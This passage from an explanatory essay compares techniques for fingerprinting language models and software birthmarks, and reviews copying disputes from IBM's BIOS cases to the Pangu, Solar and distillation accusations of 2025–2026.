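If quantisation or fine-tuning changes a matrix M by ΔM, no singular value of M can change by more than the largest singular value of ΔM. SELF also uses eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches directions that it doesn't turn. The bound on these is weaker, because a small ΔM can change the eigenvalues of some matrices a lot.

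GhostSpec compares the singular values of two matrix products at each layer. Its more detailed measure has a maximum of about 0.976. On this measure, Llama 2 7B scored 0.953 and 0.976 with two fine-tuned descendants, and 0.889 and 0.905 with two much smaller pruned ones. Unrelated models mostly scored near zero, but OPT 6.7B scored 0.50, so the measure needs a carefully chosen threshold.

### Matching hidden units

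Zhu and colleagues use another symmetry to calculate how likely a match is to occur by chance. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which are intermediate values between two weight matrices. Their order doesn't affect the output, and because the starting weights are random, every order is equally likely. If two models started independently, the first unit in one is therefore no more likely to resemble the first unit in the other than any other unit in the same layer.

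The researchers match each unit with a similar one in the other model and check whether matched units occupy the same positions. This gives an exact p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong if the models had independent starting weights. The p-value is valid whatever data the developers used, even if they trained both models on the same texts.

Among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, all 69 related pairs had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could represent, even though one descendant had been trained on 750 billion more tokens. But this test relies on the original order of the units, and it failed to detect copies that the researchers had rotated and reordered.

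Their matching test doesn't rely on the order. In Llama and many other models, each unit multiplies two values that come from separate weight matrices. Reordering the units without changing the output seems to require the same order for both. The test therefore has four steps:

1. Feed the same text to both models and record the two values for every unit.
2. Match the units of the two models by their first values.
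3. Match them again by their second values, without using the first result.
4. Check whether the two matchings agree.

Suppose a copy contains the original's three units in the order 3, 1, 2. Both matchings then pair the original's first, second and third units with the copy's second, third and first, respectively. For independent models, the two matchings would agree only by chance. Rotating the hidden states has no effect because the rotation cancels before the model computes these values.

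All three disguised copies scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, including copies of models that had already been fine-tuned. The scores of 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. About seven of those pairs should fall below 0.05 by chance, and one independent model did score 0.049 with Llama 2 7B, so an examiner needs a much stricter threshold.

These scores aren't exact p-values, because the researchers couldn't prove that every output-preserving change keeps the two values together. They tried to defeat the test by replacing one layer's hidden units with new ones trained from scratch to imitate the old ones. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the test still detected the relationship every time. They didn't retrain all the layers at once.

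The test also works on parts of models. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Like a software birthmark, it doesn't show which model came first, and it can't distinguish a model and its derivative from two models derived from the same parent.

### Patterns of activity

FNF, the method from Liu and colleagues, compares how activity inside two models rises and falls over the same text. It takes ten Wikipedia passages and uses a statistical technique for separating mixed signals to find 64 groups of coordinates in each model. It then averages each group's activity at every token and takes the highest correlation between any group in one model and any group in the other.

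Reordering the coordinates moves the members of a group but doesn't change their activity, and reordered copies scored at least 0.997. Unlike REEF, FNF also recognised the Vicuna model with half its weights removed, scoring it 0.68.

But Qwen2.5 7B scored between 0.46 and 0.58 with an older Qwen model and with two smaller versions of Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues regard this as a success because the models belong to the same series. If their developers trained them separately, they aren't derived models, and the scores probably reflect similar training. Some true descendants scored no higher, and Vicuna scored only 0.60 with Llama 2 7B Chat, which has the same base.

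The table compares the fingerprints. The rows use different models and scales, and a low score indicates a relationship only in the matching test.

| Fingerprint | Disguised copies | Fine-tuned models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector | About 0 after a random rotation (calculated) | 0.68 to 0.93 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| HuRef | 0.03 to 0.16 after rotation | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
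| Matching test | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ after rotation | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Spread between 0 and 1 |
| REEF's measure | 1.00 after reordering | 0.74 to 1.00 | 0.25 to 0.91 |
| GhostSpec | 0.976 after reordering | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.00 to 0.50 |
| FNF | 0.997 or more after reordering | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

A measure that scores well after reordering doesn't always score well after rotation. REEF's measure does, because the same algebra applies to both. GhostSpec does too if the examiner includes the scale factors. FNF has no such guarantee, because its groups consist of individual coordinates and a general rotation mixes every coordinate with the others. Liu and colleagues tested only reordering and rescaling, so FNF's performance under a full rotation is unknown.

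## Disputes over real programs and models

Researchers who test a birthmark or fingerprint know which programs or models are copies, because they made or selected the copies themselves. In a real dispute, the accused company may be the only one that knows whether it copied, and it can offer another explanation for each match. Copiers also choose their alterations for their own purposes, often with a lot of money at stake.

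### Register order in IBM's code

IBM's PC-AT, a personal computer from 1984, stored its BIOS in ROM, a memory chip with permanent contents. The BIOS is the code that starts the computer and operates its keyboard, screen and disks. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), IBM used the order in which this code saved and restored registers as evidence when it sued companies that had copied the ROM.

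A routine that needs some of the processor's registers first saves their contents, then restores them in reverse order when it finishes. Four registers can be saved in 4! = 24 orders, which usually work equally well. If programmers chose at random, the chance of ten such routines all matching would be one in 24¹⁰, or about one in 63 trillion. The real chance is much higher because programmers have habits, such as saving registers in alphabetical order. The trait also has little resilience, since a copier who knows about it can easily change the order.

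The evidence about the case is thin. Anderson and Petitcolas rely on a talk that IBM's lawyer gave in London in 1985, and Myles and Collberg cite Anderson and Petitcolas. Neither paper names the court, the defendants or the outcome, so it's unclear how much the register order mattered.

Programmers wrote this kind of software by hand in assembly language, so birthmarks arose almost automatically. Compilers now choose the registers in most programs, so a matching register order may only mean that two companies used the same compiler.

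### IBM's BIOS at the US border

IBM also asked US Customs to stop imports of computers and circuit boards with copied BIOS code. Three rulings describe the evidence: U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Copyright Infringement* (1989), its January 1990 ruling of the same name, and *Copyright infringement of an IBM registered and recorded copyright* (1990). None mentions register order, so they don't confirm the story about the court case.

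| IBM program | Supplier of the other BIOS | Similarity measured by Customs | Instructions that IBM counted as copied | Importer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XT BIOS | Award | 33.19% overall, 15.84% in the same place | 640 of 1,386 | The BIOS came from Award under an agreement |
| AT BIOS | NCR | 35.8% | 585 of 760 in the hard-disk module | Phoenix, another supplier, had licensed the manufacturer |
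| EGA BIOS, for graphics | Genoa | 39.61% | 578 of 1,247 compared | It had a licence, and Customs had released an earlier shipment |

Customs decided in IBM's favour all three times. It rejected the licences because only IBM could permit copies of its code, and in the graphics case it found no licence documents.

The copied code had been altered in some of the ways that researchers test. The Award BIOS had some instructions in a different order where the order did not matter. The NCR BIOS had rearranged sections and some instructions that looked different but did the same thing. It also contained an error that IBM had since corrected. Customs considered the differences a deliberate attempt to vary the code slightly while keeping the same functions.

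However, the rulings don't report how similar an independently written BIOS would be. Any compatible BIOS has to provide many of the same functions, so some similarity is inevitable. In Myles and Collberg's test of instruction sequences, scores of 40% or less were normal for unrelated Java programs, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. IBM also did the detailed comparisons itself.

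### Mistakes that reveal copying

In *EF Johnson Co. v. Uniden Corp. of America* (1985), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota examined a compatible product much more closely. E.F. Johnson made two-way radios that automatically shared a pool of channels, and Uniden sold a cheaper radio that worked with the same system. E.F. Johnson's engineers bought a Uniden radio, read the code from its memory chip, converted it to assembly language and compared it with their own.

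Uniden's radio used a Hitachi processor instead of an Intel one, so the instructions differed. Uniden presented a line-by-line comparison to show that the programs weren't the same. The court found the comparison unconvincing because the same step can take a different number of instructions on each processor.

The court separated what Uniden needed for compatibility from what it didn't. Both radios had to recognise the sequence 1011000 to establish contact, so that match was unavoidable. Other matches were harder to explain:

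- A table for detecting transmission errors had the same arrangement in both programs, though 32 arrangements were possible.
- Both programs included a second, almost entirely unnecessary version of this table. E.F. Johnson's program had it only because two of its engineers had misunderstood each other.
- Both contained the same three useless instructions in the same routine, left over from a feature that E.F. Johnson had abandoned.
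- Both had an error that blocked calls to every dispatcher on a relay station when only one was transmitting.

Uniden's engineers admitted taking apart and studying E.F. Johnson's code. One said the three instructions were there in case Uniden added the feature later. Uniden also argued that the tables were in general scientific use and that it had copied only the idea of a compatible radio. The court rejected these arguments and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that stops sales before a full trial.

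Useless instructions and errors are strong evidence of copying, because an independent programmer has no reason to reproduce them. They survived translation to another processor because Uniden's engineers apparently didn't recognise them as mistakes. A more careful copier could have removed them without affecting how the radio worked.

### Similarity that function explains

US courts don't treat every similarity as evidence of unlawful copying. The leading method for deciding which similarities count comes from the appeals court decision in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), which Digital Law Online reproduces. Altai admitted that about 30% of its program OSCAR 3.4 came from Computer Associates' ADAPTER. It then rewrote those parts, and the new version, OSCAR 3.5, contained none of the copied code. Computer Associates argued that the structure was still too similar to ADAPTER's.

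The court set out three steps:

1. Divide the original program into levels, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. At each level, remove everything that copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, features that efficiency or outside requirements dictate, and material in the public domain.
3. Compare what remains with the suspect program.

The court gave no weight to the similar lists of operating system services the two programs used, because the operating system and the applications that worked with the programs determined which services they needed. It also disregarded similarities in efficient structure, since good programmers may independently reach the same solution. Little protected similarity remained, and Computer Associates lost its copyright claim over OSCAR 3.5. Altai didn't contest the finding that the earlier version infringed.

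A court may disregard the system calls that a copier can't remove, which is a problem for birthmarks based on those calls. It would probably also give little weight to the key instructions that two MD5 programs share.

Forensic examiners similarly try to exclude common algorithms, automatically generated code, and shared libraries and other third-party code before they attribute a match to copying.

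A dynamic birthmark could still help establish that someone copied a program, though whether the copied parts are protected is a separate question. But no known court decision has depended on such a birthmark. The comparison in Altai concerned the services each program required, not a recording of the calls it made while running.

### Two disputes that ended in admissions

Disputes between language model developers about copying have mostly taken place in public rather than in court. In May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

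Both models' weights were public. Llama3-V's weights worked with MiniCPM's code after someone renamed them, and Llama3-V behaved like a copy of MiniCPM with a little random noise added. It could also read characters on ancient bamboo slips from Tsinghua's collection. MiniCPM's developers had scanned the slips and labelled the images themselves, and hadn't published the images. The Llama3-V team denied copying, but two of its members later apologised and the team withdrew the model.

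The model's ability to read the bamboo slips was evidence of copying, much like the useless instructions in Uniden's radio. An independent team would have had neither the data nor an obvious reason to teach its model to read the slips.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a quantised model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an early model, which Mistral had made by further training Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues' test also links Miqu to Llama 2.

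Mistral had obtained Llama 2 from Meta's public release, so Miqu's link to Llama 2 wasn't evidence of theft. The leaked file came from Mistral's own model and was released without authorisation. A fingerprint that correctly connected Miqu with Llama 2 would have identified Miqu's origin without showing who had done something wrong.

These admissions confirm where altered models came from, but nobody can calculate a method's error rate from them. They cover only models that already looked suspicious and whose makers eventually admitted the connection. They leave out copies that nobody noticed and accusations that nobody could confirm or refute.

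### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025. Four days later, an anonymous group or person called HonestAGI claimed that the model derived from Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 14B. Zhang (2025) reports that the main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' attention weights, which help determine how a model uses earlier tokens. HonestAGI suggested that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen by expanding it into a larger model and continuing its training.

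The fingerprint measured the spread of the attention weights at each layer and compared how that spread changed across the layers of two models. If a trend common to most models accounts for 93% of the variation between layers in each model, and the rest is unrelated, their correlation will be 0.93. HonestAGI's score would therefore be strong evidence only if independent models with similar designs scored much lower.

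Comparing individual hidden units, as Zhu and colleagues do, would be a better test, because a common trend across layers doesn't make particular units in one model match particular units in the other.

HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named the Qwen team. This suggests that Huawei used some of Qwen's code, but a company can run its own weights with someone else's open-source code. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged drawing on other open-source code. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei said it had properly licensed and marked this code.

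Huawei's research lab denied the central claim, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the statement. The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis has since disappeared from GitHub, where it first appeared. Neither the removal nor the denial shows that the claim was false, but the correlation and the copyright notice are too weak to settle the matter.

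### Solar and GLM

A similar dispute in South Korea ended differently. On January 1, 2026, the head of Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a national project that required participants to train their models from scratch, so a confirmed link could have disqualified it.

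The evidence was the similarity between the models' LayerNorm weights, the learned factors that scale the numbers in a hidden state. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives a similarity of 96.8% in certain sections, while Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives a cosine similarity of 0.99.

In that second analysis, Sionic AI itself explains why the number may mean little. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and often lie within a narrow range, so even unrelated sets of them point in roughly the same direction. Suppose two unrelated models have weights with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their expected cosine is

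0.5² / (0.5² + 0.05²) = 0.99.

Subtracting the average from each set first would reduce the expected cosine to about 0. Sionic AI concludes that an examiner has to compare the score with the scores of other pairs of models. A cosine of 0.99 between two refusal vectors would be much stronger evidence, because the cosine is near zero for unrelated models.

Upstage held a public session in Seoul on January 2 and disclosed the model's training record, which is a more direct answer than another similarity score. If a developer has saved the weights at many points during training, an examiner can check whether they started from random numbers and how they changed. A developer that had started from another company's model would have to fake the early part of the record.

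The accusation also concerned Upstage's code and its licence notice. According to Digital Today, the company replied that it had used parts of a public Hugging Face codebase to make the model easier to run, and had updated the notice to credit the source correctly. As with Pangu, shared code was weak evidence of where the weights came from. The Asia Business Daily reported that the dispute had been settled.

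Neither dispute involved a refusal vector, which Xu and Sheng introduced a month after the Solar accusation. No known dispute has been decided using one since.

### Accusations of distillation

The largest accusations of 2026 concern models' answers instead of their weights. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

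Fingerprints are unlikely to settle these accusations, since a student model doesn't have to share its teacher's weights, and similar answers don't prove deliberate copying. Records of who sent which prompts would be more direct evidence, especially if they showed a company collecting millions of answers through many accounts. But the American companies hold those records, so outsiders can check them only if the companies release them voluntarily or under a court order.
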